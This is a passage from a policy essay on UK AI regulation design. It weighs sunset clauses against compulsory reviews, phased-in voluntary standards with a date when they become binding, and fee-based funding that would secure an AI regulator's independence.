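A sunset clause deals with ageing more directly by making a law expire unless legislators renew it. Most of the emergency powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 expired after two years, and MPs voted every six months on whether to keep them. Sunset clauses suit a power to shut down AI systems, because ministers might misuse it and Parliament should have to justify it again. They suit safety duties less well. A company that disliked a reporting duty could wait for it to lapse, and a few opponents in a divided Congress might end it by blocking the renewal vote. A compulsory review is safer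 for such duties because the law stays in force while ministers have to report on it and propose changes. Such a review might have got the HFEA an answer to its 2023 proposals.

Legislators can also phase a law in. The Act does not explicitly cover embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells. Thompson described a Nuffield Council proposal under which scientists would follow a voluntary code for these models first, and binding law would come later. AISI's planned voluntary standards could start the same way if a statute set the date when they became compulsory. Without that date, companies would have little reason to expect binding rules.

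All these designs need an expert body that can keep up with the developers. Putting AISI into statute, as Lord Tarassenko wants, would not be enough to protect it, because a government could still stop funding it, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment. A regulator can protect itself by charging fees, as the HFEA does. But the HFEA licenses many clinics, while an AI regulator would depend on perhaps half a dozen companies. Parliament would have to make the fee compulsory and set it by law, so that no company could bargain over it.
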